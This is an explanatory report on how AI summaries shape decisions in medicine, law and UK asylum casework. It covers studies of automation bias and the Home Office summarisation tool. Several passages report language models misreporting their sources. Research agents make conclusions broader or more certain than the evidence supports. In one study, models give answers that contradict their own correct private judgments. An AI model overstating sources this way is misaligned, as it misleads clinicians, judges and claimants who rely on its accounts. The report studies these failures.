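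*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) found that laypeople took generics to apply more widely, and to be more credible, than most scientists did. A judge or caseworker reading a summary of medical research may therefore apply a broad claim more widely than a researcher would. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated generics even higher than laypeople did. ChatGPT-5 also preferred them for reporting science, which could help explain why models use them so often.

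### Emphasis and the role given to the model

Lawyers often want a summary that serves their side of a case. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, studied how such a request changes the summary. They took 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half in criminal law and half in private law, and had OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 summarize each one four times. For a criminal case, the prompt assigned the model the role of judge, prosecutor or defense attorney, or no role. Other models then listed the facts in each decision and checked which ones each summary included.

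Summaries for defense attorneys and for the attorneys in private cases included fewer of the facts than summaries for a judge or for no particular role. Lack of space probably wasn't the reason, since o1's summaries for defense attorneys averaged 670 words, about twice the length of its summaries for no particular role.

The missing facts did not clearly favor one side. Cho and colleagues compared the share of facts favorable to the defense that a summary kept with the share of unfavorable facts it kept. In summaries for defense attorneys, the share was only one to four percentage points higher for favorable facts, depending on which model did the checking. When the request specified no role, the difference was nearly five points, so a neutral request favored the defense slightly more by this measure.

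Three people with Swiss legal training read the summaries of ten cases and saw a much stronger slant than the fact counts showed. In the criminal cases, they judged all of o1's summaries for defense attorneys to favor the defense, but fewer than 20 percent of its summaries for prosecutors. Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the contrast with the fact counts suggests that much of the slant came from changed emphasis, through the order and presentation of the material. A reader could not detect this by checking which facts a summary includes.

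The slant is unsurprising because the prompt for the defense attorney told the model to begin with arguments that supported the client and to rebut the other side. A lawyer who wrote that prompt would expect the slant, but a colleague or judge who hasn't seen the prompt could mistake the summary for a neutral account. A Provenance record that includes the prompt could help prevent this.

Cho and colleagues also warn that a model might infer a user's role from earlier conversations and slant its summaries without any instruction. They did not test this. If it happens, a record of the prompt alone would not show the cause.

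### Measurements on newer models

The clinical studies above used versions of GPT-4, and Peters and Chin-Yee tested their newest models in March 2025. Grawitch later tried their three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the broad claims did not reliably appear, but he used only one article and calls the test anecdotal. Two larger studies from late 2026 suggest that overstatement remains common. Neither repeats the clinical tests, so they don't update the 1.47 percent figure.

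In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) examined reports that AI systems write after searching many sources. They looked for conclusions that had some support in the cited documents but were more certain or broader in scope than the evidence as a whole justified. For each conclusion, one program searched the cited documents for support and another for limits and contradictions. A model then compared the conclusion with everything they found and scored it from 1 (no overstatement) to 5. The table shows the range across four sets of questions.

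| System | Materially overstated (3 or higher) | Severely overstated (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (Luna and Sol) | 23–32% | 1–4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 3–9% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% |

A complete invention would score 5, and at most 1.2 percent of the conclusions from GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5 received that score. Overstatement was therefore far more common than invention in these reports. This is a problem for readers who rely on spotting false statements, because an overstated conclusion is based on real sources and looks well supported.

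These percentages come from a model's judgments, and a report based on many web pages differs from a summary of one patient's chart. The percentages also reverse the earlier ranking, in which Claude kept closest to its sources. The tasks and scoring differed too much to show that Claude has become worse, but a hospital or law firm can't assume that the most faithful model on one task will be the most faithful on another.

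The second study suggests that a model can overstate a source even when it can judge the source correctly. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six leading systems whether anyone had already studied certain research questions. He took 40 of the questions from newly accepted papers and kept those papers out of the models' searches, so the right answer was no. When he required a yes or no, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98 percent of the questions to be unstudied. In its ordinary answers, it made this clear for only 8 percent. Most of the other answers acknowledged that the question was open but said related work had already covered most of it.

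The systems also overstated what individual papers covered. On the same 40 questions, their output included 43 claims that a cited paper answered the question fully or almost fully, and 34 of those claims were wrong. When Zyskind had the models check the papers separately, they rejected 31 of those 34 claims.

Zyskind gave 22 models the same papers. The more capable models tended to judge the questions more accurately but had a larger gap between their judgments and their ordinary answers. If the same is true of professional summaries, a hospital can't count on a better model to close that gap.

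A separate check may work better than a general request for accuracy. Zyskind used a fixed template to build new answers from each model's yes-or-no judgment and its checks of the cited papers. This raised GPT-6 Astra's share of clear answers from 8 to 95 percent. Asking the models to state their judgment first helped much less. When all six systems had the same papers, it raised the share across them from 52 to 63 percent. Those answers usually began correctly, but the rest of the text still made the question sound partly answered.

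## When AI condenses and ranks people's own accounts

Self-reports are people's own descriptions of their condition or case, given on symptom forms, in calls to legal aid offices and in asylum interviews. A doctor can check a chart summary against the chart, but self-reports are harder to check because often no other record exists of a patient's pain or an asylum seeker's persecution.

### The speaker's words as evidence

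In a self-report, the wording, hesitations and order of events can all be evidence. Suppose an official asks an asylum seeker how she came to sign a confession, and she answers through an interpreter: "They took me to the other room. I don't want to say. After that I signed." The AI summary reads "The claimant signed a confession in detention". That is true, but her answer also suggests that something happened in the other room, that she finds it hard to talk about, and that it made her sign. The summary gives the official no reason to ask about it again, more gently, as he might if he had read her words.

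Three barristers expect this to be a common problem. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion for the British digital rights organization Open Rights Group, they cite research in which language models struggled with subtext when summarizing short stories. They think much of the crucial information in an asylum interview also lies in the subtext. They are inferring from fiction, and models may do better or worse on interviews.

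A distortion can also change how honest the speaker seems. If the claimant says twice that soldiers came in March, and the summary says "May" once, the official may think she contradicted herself. If she gave two different dates and the summary keeps only one, her account will look more consistent than it was. In both cases, the official is judging her credibility partly on changes the model made.

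The claimant would probably notice such an error at once, but she can't see the summary. Illingworth (2026) points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that asylum seekers in the UK can correct the record of their interview but not the AI summary of it. The barristers are less worried about a judge who uses AI to summarize long correspondence before a hearing, because the lawyers at the hearing can correct any misunderstanding.

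Even the full interview record leaves out tone of voice, and an interpreter has chosen many of its words. Tuckett (2026), the UK's independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, reports in *An inspection of asylum casework* that his inspectors found cases in which officials had asked applicants to limit their answers. A summary of such an interview condenses an account that the official had already cut short.

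### Accounts ranked too low to read

Software that condenses an account changes what a professional learns about one person. Triage software ranks many people's accounts and can keep a professional from seeing one of them, even without altering a word of it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the Home Office, the UK ministry that decides asylum claims, also prioritizes cases with a tool called Ipic.

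Suppose a clinic receives 200 patient messages in a day, and a nurse has time to read 50. A model ranks the messages by urgency, and she reads the top 50. Ten of the 200 patients need care that day.

| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages the nurse reads | 8 | 42 | 50 |
| Messages she does not reach | 2 | 148 | 150 |

One of the two patients she misses wrote, "A bit short of breath on the stairs, probably just my age." He played down his symptoms, and the model treated his description as accurate.

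The nurse can tell from her own reading that 8 of the 50 messages were urgent, but not that the model found 8 of the 10 urgent ones, because that depends on messages she hasn't read. Labels on the 50 messages wouldn't help, even if each one accurately showed that AI ranked the message, gave the reason and linked to the patient's full text. She still wouldn't learn about the man on the stairs, because his message isn't among the 50.

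A label on the whole list can help slightly more. A nurse who saw "150 messages below this line, unread" would know that something was missing, though not which message mattered. To find out, someone has to read some of the low-ranked messages. If a colleague read 15 of the 150 at random, the chance of finding at least one of the two urgent messages would be about 19 percent. Over ten such days, it would be about 88 percent. The clinic would soon learn that its ranking missed urgent cases, but most of those patients would still have waited.

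Selection can also mislead professionals about people in general. In a legal aid office, for example, a model might rank tenants' requests by how close each tenant seems to eviction. Tenants who have received court papers quote them and use the word "eviction", so they rank high. A tenant who writes "the landlord says we should be gone by Friday" ranks lower, although she may have less time. Lawyers who read only the top of the list could conclude that nearly all local tenants in trouble have court papers, and plan their services around them. Every account they read may be complete and exact, but they would still be misled because the ranking led them to miss whole people rather than single facts.

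### The Home Office pilots of 2024

The best-documented case of AI condensing people's own accounts is the Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool. An asylum interview can produce a transcript of 50 pages or more. The tool uses a language model to write a short summary of the transcript, which helps the official deciding the claim learn or recall the case. It does not rank claims or recommend a decision.

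The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week pilots in the same two offices.

| | May–June 2024 | September–October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Officials with the tool | 60 | 45 |
| Officials without it | 15 | 15 |
| Users who answered the survey | 26 | 6 |

Officials logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. Transcript reviews took 23 minutes less on average with the tool, a saving of 32 percent. That works out to about 72 minutes per review without the tool and 49 with it. The officials recorded the times themselves, and the Home Office had chosen the two offices because they were available.

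Technical specialists checked every summary before an official saw it. They removed 9 percent because the summaries were inaccurate or missing information, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. Even after this screening, 23 percent of users said they were not fully confident in the summaries. This is limited evidence, because the 23 percent seems to represent six of the 26 people who answered the first survey. The Home Office left out the second survey because so few people had replied. In the first survey, 77 percent said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42 percent thought it contained the right amount of information.

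The summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers left out references to keep the pilot technically simple. Some users told interviewers that they saved little time as a result.

Reviewers measured the effect on decisions by checking a sample from both groups with the Home Office's usual quality system. A similar proportion passed in each group, and the reviewers blamed none of the failures on the tool. This is mildly reassuring about good summaries but provides almost no evidence about bad ones, because the specialists had already removed those they found. The pilots therefore did not test whether an official would notice a faulty summary, which is what matters most for a claimant.

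It is also unclear which groups the errors affect most. The Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but had too few cases to test every group. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) notes that nobody has published how the faulty 9 percent were spread across nationalities, languages or complex cases.

### What changed after the rollout

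Norris (2026), then minister for asylum, told Parliament in *Asylum* on April 28 that the tool had become operational the day before. In another answer that day, Norris wrote that it was not yet operational. Open Rights Group says the tool was released to all asylum caseworkers that month. Claimants do not learn that officials use it because the Home Office releases no "process and/or tooling details" to them, according to Norris.

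The figures published since then are worse than the pilots'. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026 and failed 22 percent of them. They then gave 56 summaries a second review, and 30 failed. If only those 30 count, 15 percent of the 203 were unfit for use.

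The two checks used different standards, so the rise from 9 percent may not mean that the tool got worse. Illingworth quotes the Home Office's description of the new marking form, which has five criteria. A summary fails if it is "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores too low for factual consistency. Specialists also score whether it left out the most important facts, but it can't fail for a low score on that criterion. An accurate summary that never mentioned the claimant's torture could pass if the specialist still found it useful for orientation. In the pilots, missing information had been a reason to remove a summary. The new standard seems more lenient about omissions, which makes the higher failure rate more worrying. But the Home Office has not fully explained its procedure, and the 203 may not be typical.

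The more important change is that specialists no longer check every summary, as they did in the pilots. In live use, they checked 203 while the Home Office handled an estimated 70,000 cases, or about three for every thousand cases. The estimate is based on average monthly caseloads, and the number of summaries is not public, so the true share of summaries checked could be higher.

An authorship label such as "Written by AI" would not show this change, and officials already know that the tool uses AI. A review status would show it. In the pilots, an accurate status would have been "A specialist has checked this summary against the transcript". For nearly all summaries since April, it would have been "Nobody has checked this summary". An official who remembers the pilots could reasonably trust the tool more than it now deserves.

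There is no sign yet that the tool has sped up the system. In Open Rights Group's analysis of Home Office data, the monthly number of initial decisions since April was about 42 percent lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average wait between interview and decision was 29 percent longer. Many other things affect these figures, so they don't show that the tool slowed anyone down. The 23 minutes are still only a result from a small trial.

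*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October by the campaigners Open Rights Group, called on the Home Office to suspend this tool and a related one that searches country policy. Later that month, Bot Mutiny relayed a report in WIRED that the borders inspector had asked the group for more information while choosing topics for next year's inspections. The data regulator was investigating the Home Office's refusal to explain how staff use the tools and what training they receive. The Home Office said it had committed to publishing updated evaluations.

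Those evaluations may have to cover a different model. WIRED reported that the tools run on GPT-4, which OpenAI plans to retire in January. Open Rights Group instead identifies the model as GPT-4o, which came later. A newer model might make fewer errors, but the Home Office would have to measure them again.

### The "human in the loop" argument

The Home Office's main defense is that the tool keeps a "human in the loop" because an official makes every decision and the summary is only an aid. Critics reply in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a June 2 briefing (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), that having a human sign off on the decision does not help if AI has shaped what that person read.

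The official can protect a claimant from a bad summary only if he reads the transcript, reads it independently of the summary, and has time to notice and follow up a difference. If each condition held in 90 percent of cases, whether or not the others did, all three would hold in only about 73 percent.

#### Reading the transcript

The rules support the Home Office here. Norris told Parliament that officials must read all the evidence specific to a claimant before deciding, and that quality checks cover whether they considered every document submitted. Alsherif and Deen wrote five weeks later that caseworkers don't have to verify AI output against the source. Both statements may be true, because an official can read a transcript from start to finish, as the rules require, without comparing it with the summary.

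The barristers accept that there is no legal problem if officials consider the source material in full. They doubt that officials do, because they can't see how the tool would then save time. Illingworth argues that the 23 minutes saved are time officials would have spent reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that they read the summary instead.

That conclusion is too strong, because the time saving is consistent with careful reading as well as with skimming. Users described the summary as a refresher, and it could save an official from rereading a transcript when he returns to a case after several weeks. Knowing the outline may also make a long interview quicker to read. A review took 49 minutes with the tool, which is enough time to read 50 pages at about a page a minute. A log of which pages officials opened, and for how long, would help to distinguish careful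 reading from skimming. The barristers found no public information about any technical measure that stops an official from relying on the summary alone.

#### Reading it independently

Many officials conducted the interview themselves, which gives them a source of knowledge that the doctor with a chart summary lacks. In a survey of 252 decision-makers for Tuckett's inspection, 73 percent said they often or always applied the "interview-decide" model, in which the same person interviews the claimant and decides the claim. An official who remembers the claimant falling silent may notice that the summary leaves it out. This is probably the best argument for the Home Office's position, though it weakens as the wait between interview and decision grows.

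The tool's main benefit also makes users' reading of the transcript less independent. Users said that the tool oriented them to the basis of a claim, so they read the transcript with the model's version already in mind. In the invented interview, an official who has read "signed a confession in detention" might skim the page about the other room because he thinks he knows what it contains.

None of the 11 users the Home Office interviewed felt that a summary had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence that summaries have no influence, because officials would not know what they had missed if a summary drew their attention away from a passage. A better test would give officials summaries with known errors and count how many they catch.

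#### Having time to notice

Tuckett's survey suggests that decision-makers are short of time. Of those who answered, 86 percent disagreed that their targets were set at the right level, and 84 percent said senior managers prioritized the quantity of their work over its quality. The survey dates from July 2025, before the rollout, and only six respondents had used the summarization tool. The people who replied may have been unhappier than their colleagues. Still, the inspectors heard the same complaint in interviews and found that managers had raised productivity targets that July without a matching emphasis on quality.

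Supporters of the tool could use the same evidence. If officials have too little time, saving 23 minutes per case might let them read the difficult passages more carefully, and the barristers agree that a lighter mental load would probably improve decisions. Officials working mostly without the tool were also unreliable. The inspectors found that only 54 percent of sampled decisions in the year to October 2025 were satisfactory, against a target of 75 percent. But the benefit depends on officials keeping the time they save. If managers expect them to decide more cases instead, they will have more summaries to check and no more time for each.

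Officials sent seven reports to the inbox for bad summaries in four months, according to Illingworth. If 15 percent of summaries were unfit, even 1,000 summaries would have included about 150 bad ones. Officials may have noticed many of these without reporting them, so the number of reports is a poor measure of errors and weak evidence that officials' vigilance guards against them.

Because the summary lacks references, an official who doubts one sentence may have to search 50 pages for its basis. The barristers suggest replacing the summary with an index, which might list paragraphs 10, 34 and 56 as describing the claimant's torture. The official would then read about it in her own words, including her hesitations. An index can still omit a relevant paragraph, so he would have to read the rest of the transcript too.

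## Automation bias in reading and editing summaries

An asylum official may miss an error in an AI summary because they trusted the tool too much, because they had good reason to trust it, or because they had no time to read the transcript. People often call all three automation bias, but they need different remedies. A warning label might make a trusting official more careful, but it doesn't give officials more time to read the transcript.

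### The definition and its origin

The term "automation bias" comes from research on pilots. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied what happens when people work with a computer that monitors a system and recommends actions. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes Mosier and colleagues, who define the bias as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The person takes the computer's output as a shortcut and stops looking for other evidence, or stops thinking about it.

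The definition covers two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong output. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the computer did not flag it.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick of NASA. Eighty student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half with a computer aid and half with instruments alone. The researchers told both groups that the instruments were 100 percent reliable, so anyone who read them could tell when the aid was wrong. This matters because following a wrong output is a sign of bias only if the person had evidence against it.

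For a reader of AI summaries, automation bias therefore means following a summary when the available evidence should have led them to reject or question it. Suppose the invented patient's summary lists a penicillin allergy but also mentions that he took amoxicillin last year without problems. A doctor who overlooks the second statement and treats the allergy as certain shows automation bias. But if the patient is unconscious and the doctor has only the words "penicillin allergy", she is right to choose another drug, even if the allergy later turns out to be false.

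### Justified reliance, anchoring and lack of time

Relying on a tool that is usually right can be sensible. In an experiment in Skitka's research report *Automation*, people with a computer aid responded correctly to about 89 percent of events, compared with 84 percent for people without one. The aid was 88 percent reliable, so its users did about as well as if they had followed it every time, though they could have done better by catching its mistakes.

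It is harder to judge a doctor who could open the chart but doesn't. Whether she should open it depends on how often the summaries are wrong, how long checking takes and how much harm a mistake would do. If the summary lists a penicillin allergy, avoiding the drug usually does little harm. If it lists none, prescribing penicillin could kill a patient whose allergy the model left out. Checking is therefore more important when no allergy is listed, although nothing in the summary would prompt the doctor to check.

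The aim is therefore for people to rely on AI only when its advice deserves it, rather than to trust it less in general. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* and recommend that researchers focus on this "appropriate trust" among clinicians. They found that software that explains its suggestions can increase trust, possibly including trust in wrong suggestions.

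Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to whatever one sees first, which may be a computer's output, a colleague's opinion or an irrelevant number. A doctor who reads "penicillin allergy" in a colleague's note and then discounts the evidence against it is anchoring without any automation. Anchoring may account for some of the harm from bad AI advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice lowered accuracy whether the label attributed it to an AI or a person.

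Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured both effects in 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked without AI, then repeated the task after a two-week break with an AI's estimates. The AI's estimates influenced their final answers nearly as much as their own earlier estimates did.

That influence isn't necessarily a mistake. Rosbach and colleagues note that it is generally rational to move halfway toward good independent advice, and the experts were more accurate overall with the AI. Automation bias was clearer when experts who had been right on their own switched to the AI's wrong answer, which happened at a rate of about 7 percent.

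People may also not notice that a summary has influenced them. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries, found that the summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it that way. Some participants were influenced by summaries they had marked as unhelpful. The asylum officials who told the Home Office that they had felt no such influence may also have been influenced without noticing.

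Lack of time can cause the same mistakes without any bias. A doctor with two minutes may miss the entry about the rash whether she reads an AI summary, reads a colleague's summary or skims the chart herself. But time pressure can also make people rely more on a tool. Rosbach and colleagues set a time limit for half of the images. When time was limited, the experts relied more on the AI, and wrong advice led them further from the truth, though it did not mislead them more often.

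An experimenter can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. If the mistakes disappear when readers have longer, the cause was mainly a lack of time. If they remain when the same words come from a person, the cause is not specific to automation. The experiment also needs a group that works without the tool, to show how many of the mistakes the tool caused.

### Errors with and without an automated aid

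In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe drugs for nine invented patients. Each patient's list of requested drugs contained one that was dangerous for that patient. For three patients, the software warned the student about the dangerous drug. For another three, it missed the dangerous drug and warned about a safe one. For the remaining three, it did no checking, and the students knew this.

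| Share of cases | No software checks | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student prescribed the dangerous drug (error of omission) | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Student left out the safe drug (error of commission) | 7% | 5% | 64% |

Lyell and colleagues had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference, which they could open from the prescribing screen. Because the students had easy access to the evidence they needed, their extra errors fit the definition of automation bias well.

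The students missed the dangerous drug in nearly half the cases even without the software. Wrong alerts raised the miss rate by 29 percentage points, and only that increase can count as automation bias. An experiment that compared wrong alerts only with correct ones would have found a gap of about 70 points, most of it due to the benefit of correct alerts.

Longer cases and interruptions made no significant difference to automation bias, which suggests a heavier workload doesn't always make it worse. Lyell and colleagues also cite studies of what they call "looking but not seeing", in which some people looked at all the evidence they needed and still followed a wrong recommendation.

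A summary can lead to errors of omission in much the same way as an alert system that stays silent. If a summary lists no allergies, the doctor may conclude that the patient has none. If the model left an allergy out, the doctor's error of omission is her failure to look for it. To avoid that error, she has to think to check for allergies herself, but she is reading the summary so that she doesn't have to go through the whole chart.

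Readers notice some gaps when asked to look. In the San Diego trial, the ten physicians sent Kahl and colleagues 147 sets of comments. When they reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than invented information. But they were testing the tool, whereas a doctor in ordinary work reads a summary to treat the patient.

### Physicians given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan that tested whether training protects doctors from a language model's errors. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Between June and August 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their usual references, and could consult or ignore recommendations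 from ChatGPT-4o.

For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The other half had recommendations with no planted errors. About 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Three doctors then scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in.

| Average score | Error-free recommendations | Errors in three of six |
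|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gap in diagnostic reasoning averaged 14 points across all six cases (95 percent confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap in those cases was about 28 points.

Some of that gap may not be automation bias. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), lists only the two groups, so nobody worked without AI. Physicians given the flawed recommendations received bad advice and also lost good advice. In Lyell and colleagues' experiment, the loss of good advice explained more than half of the equivalent gap. The trial also gave everyone the 20 hours of training, so its results show that the training did not prevent the problem, but not whether the training reduced it.

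Experience doesn't remove the problem either. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. This experiment also compared wrong suggestions with correct ones, not with reading without AI suggestions.

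Some evidence suggests that professionals are less prone to automation bias than most experiments imply. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field, as did three more studies that found only weak evidence of bias. Five of the nine studies that found bias recruited online workers, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answers.

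Low effort may well explain much of the bias in online experiments, but it can't easily explain the mammogram results, since those readers were radiologists doing a familiar task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. A hospital therefore can't apply a rate from one of these experiments to its own summaries.

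All these experiments tested advice rather than summaries, so they probably understate the danger of summaries for errors of omission. The Pakistani physicians had the whole case in front of them and could check a suggested diagnosis against it. A doctor with only a chart summary has to open the chart, which takes longer, and she may not know that a fact is missing.

Studies of automated recommendations may overstate how often summaries lead to errors of commission. A recommendation names a diagnosis or a drug, so a doctor who follows a wrong one makes a wrong decision. A summary usually gives only the facts. A wrong fact leads to a wrong decision only if the decision depends on it, and the doctor may know something else that prevents the mistake. It is also uncertain whether fluent writing makes automation bias worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but reports finding no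 study that tested it directly.

### Physicians who edited AI drafts

Experiments in which doctors edit AI text are closer to the everyday use of summaries. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) studied 100 patient admissions from December 2023 at NYU Langone Health in New York. A hospital course is the part of a discharge summary that recounts what happened during the stay. For each patient, the researchers had one hospital course written by a physician and one written by a language model inside the hospital's record system.

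Ten residents, who are doctors in specialist training, edited the AI and physician versions without knowing which was which. They had ten minutes to review the patient's record and three minutes to improve each pair of texts. The researchers adjusted for length and found that the residents changed 31.5 percent of the AI text and 44.8 percent of the physicians' text. The edits to the AI text also changed its meaning less.

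Senior hospital physicians then compared the edited summaries. They found the AI ones more complete and about equally concise and coherent, but with more confabulations (statements the record did not support). Confabulation scores differed by about one point on a ten-point scale. The doctors who reviewed the summaries had left these errors in, even though they had just read the records.

In Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, lead author William Small cites this as a danger of automation bias and warns that AI can convince clinicians that its text is correct. The study doesn't quite show automation bias, because the residents did not know which drafts came from AI and so could not have trusted them for that reason. They may have made fewer changes because the AI drafts needed fewer. The edited versions received similar overall scores, which fits that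 explanation. Polished sentences may also have hidden the errors, and three minutes left little time to look for them.

Whatever the cause, the finding shows that unsupported statements can survive editing even when the editor doesn't know that AI wrote them. The study can't show whether an authorship label would have helped, since neither text had one. NYU Langone has since added links from every fact in its AI summaries to the original notes and plans a randomized trial of the tool.

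In *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, Biro and Ratwani describe how they gave 20 primary care physicians 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained errors that the researchers had chosen. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, three of these were a typo in a drug's name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot. In the fourth, the AI missed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, and treated the symptoms as a stomach bug.

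On average the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error. Only five noticed that the reply about the child ignored the ketoacidosis. Yet 90 percent of the physicians said afterwards that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75 percent considered them safe to use.

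Some of the physicians edited a draft but left its error in place. Medical Economics reports that between 35 and 45 percent sent each faulty message unedited, but at least 65 percent missed each error, so at least a fifth must have edited the message without correcting the mistake. Edits are weak evidence that someone has checked a text, so readers could infer little about its accuracy from a label such as "edited by Dr. Adams".

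The reply about the child shows how a draft can lead to an error of omission. The physicians could read the warning signs in the patient's message, but a draft about stomach bugs gives a tired doctor an acceptable answer before she has asked what else the symptoms could mean. The researchers also suggest that the 14 sound drafts made the physicians less vigilant. If so, a more accurate tool could leave its users less able to catch the errors that remain.

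The study had no group of physicians who wrote their own replies, so it can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis without a draft. The patients were also fictitious. Draft replies differ from summaries, though a doctor edits both by comparing a finished text with a source she may have read only quickly.

In practice, health professionals reject many AI drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used only 19.4 percent of the drafts. This low rate of use limits how many errors can reach patients, but it doesn't show that professionals catch the errors in the drafts they do use.

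Thorough checking also takes time. Biro and Ratwani separately tested software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Physicians spent almost four and a half minutes correcting each of 44 notes, which contained an average of 2.88 errors, most often omissions. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details in drafted messages can also give physicians more editing to do. A hospital that buys such a tool to save time may be relying on its doctors to check less than they should.

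### Judges given AI and training

A large field experiment on AI in the courts had more encouraging results. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan, about half the country's total, to three groups. They built an assistant called JudgeGPT, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models and a library of about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and laws. For each question, software finds ten relevant passages, and the model's answer cites them in footnotes that the judge can open.

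| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in judicial work |
| General training with access | 180 | Yes | Technology and law |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law |

The targeted course consisted of six 90-minute lectures with practical assignments. Judges practiced research, summarizing and drafting, and repeatedly checked the output against its sources. They then submitted about 212 prompts each to the tool, compared with 25 for judges with general training.

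Court records are available only by district, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts with different shares of judges in the targeted group. In a district with the median share, about 20 percent, the courts resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3 percent. When the share of trained judges increased by 20 percentage points, appeals fell by about 0.15 per 1,000 resolved cases, or less than 1 percent.

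The increase is surprisingly large for the amount of use. If the 20 percent of judges with targeted training accounted for all of it, each resolved about 30 percent more cases, yet they logged in only about 60 times in 40 weeks. The training itself may have helped, or the comparison may reflect some other difference between districts.

The two experiments measured different things, so these results don't contradict the physicians' trial. Nobody planted errors in JudgeGPT's answers, so nobody knows how many errors the judges saw or caught. The judges also used the tool mainly for legal research and help with writing, not to replace reading the case file.

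The targeted training led judges to make fewer open-ended legal queries, whose answers are hard to verify, and more requests to improve or summarize text. A judge who asks JudgeGPT to improve her own paragraph can easily see whether its meaning has changed. Training people to choose tasks they can check may be more promising than training them to spot errors, which was not enough to protect the physicians in the earlier Pakistani trial. Summarizing is a less certain improvement, since a judge can check a summary easily only if she has read the original.

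### Whether appeal rates can reveal over-reliance

Mehmood and colleagues treat appeals as a rough measure of the quality of decisions, reasonably assuming that losing parties would challenge careless ones more often. A large rise in appeals would have been a warning that judges relied too heavily on the tool, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that they did not.

Suppose over-reliance led to the wrong outcome in 1 percent of the trained judges' cases. An average district resolves about 29,200 cases a year. If a fifth of the judges have the tool and handle a fifth of the cases, they decide 5,840 cases and get about 58 wrong because of over-reliance. If one in five of the people harmed appeals when they otherwise would not have, the district receives about 12 extra appeals. Based on the study's figures, such a district already has at least 430 appeals a year, so the increase would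 be less than 3 percent. Ordinary differences between districts and years could easily hide it.

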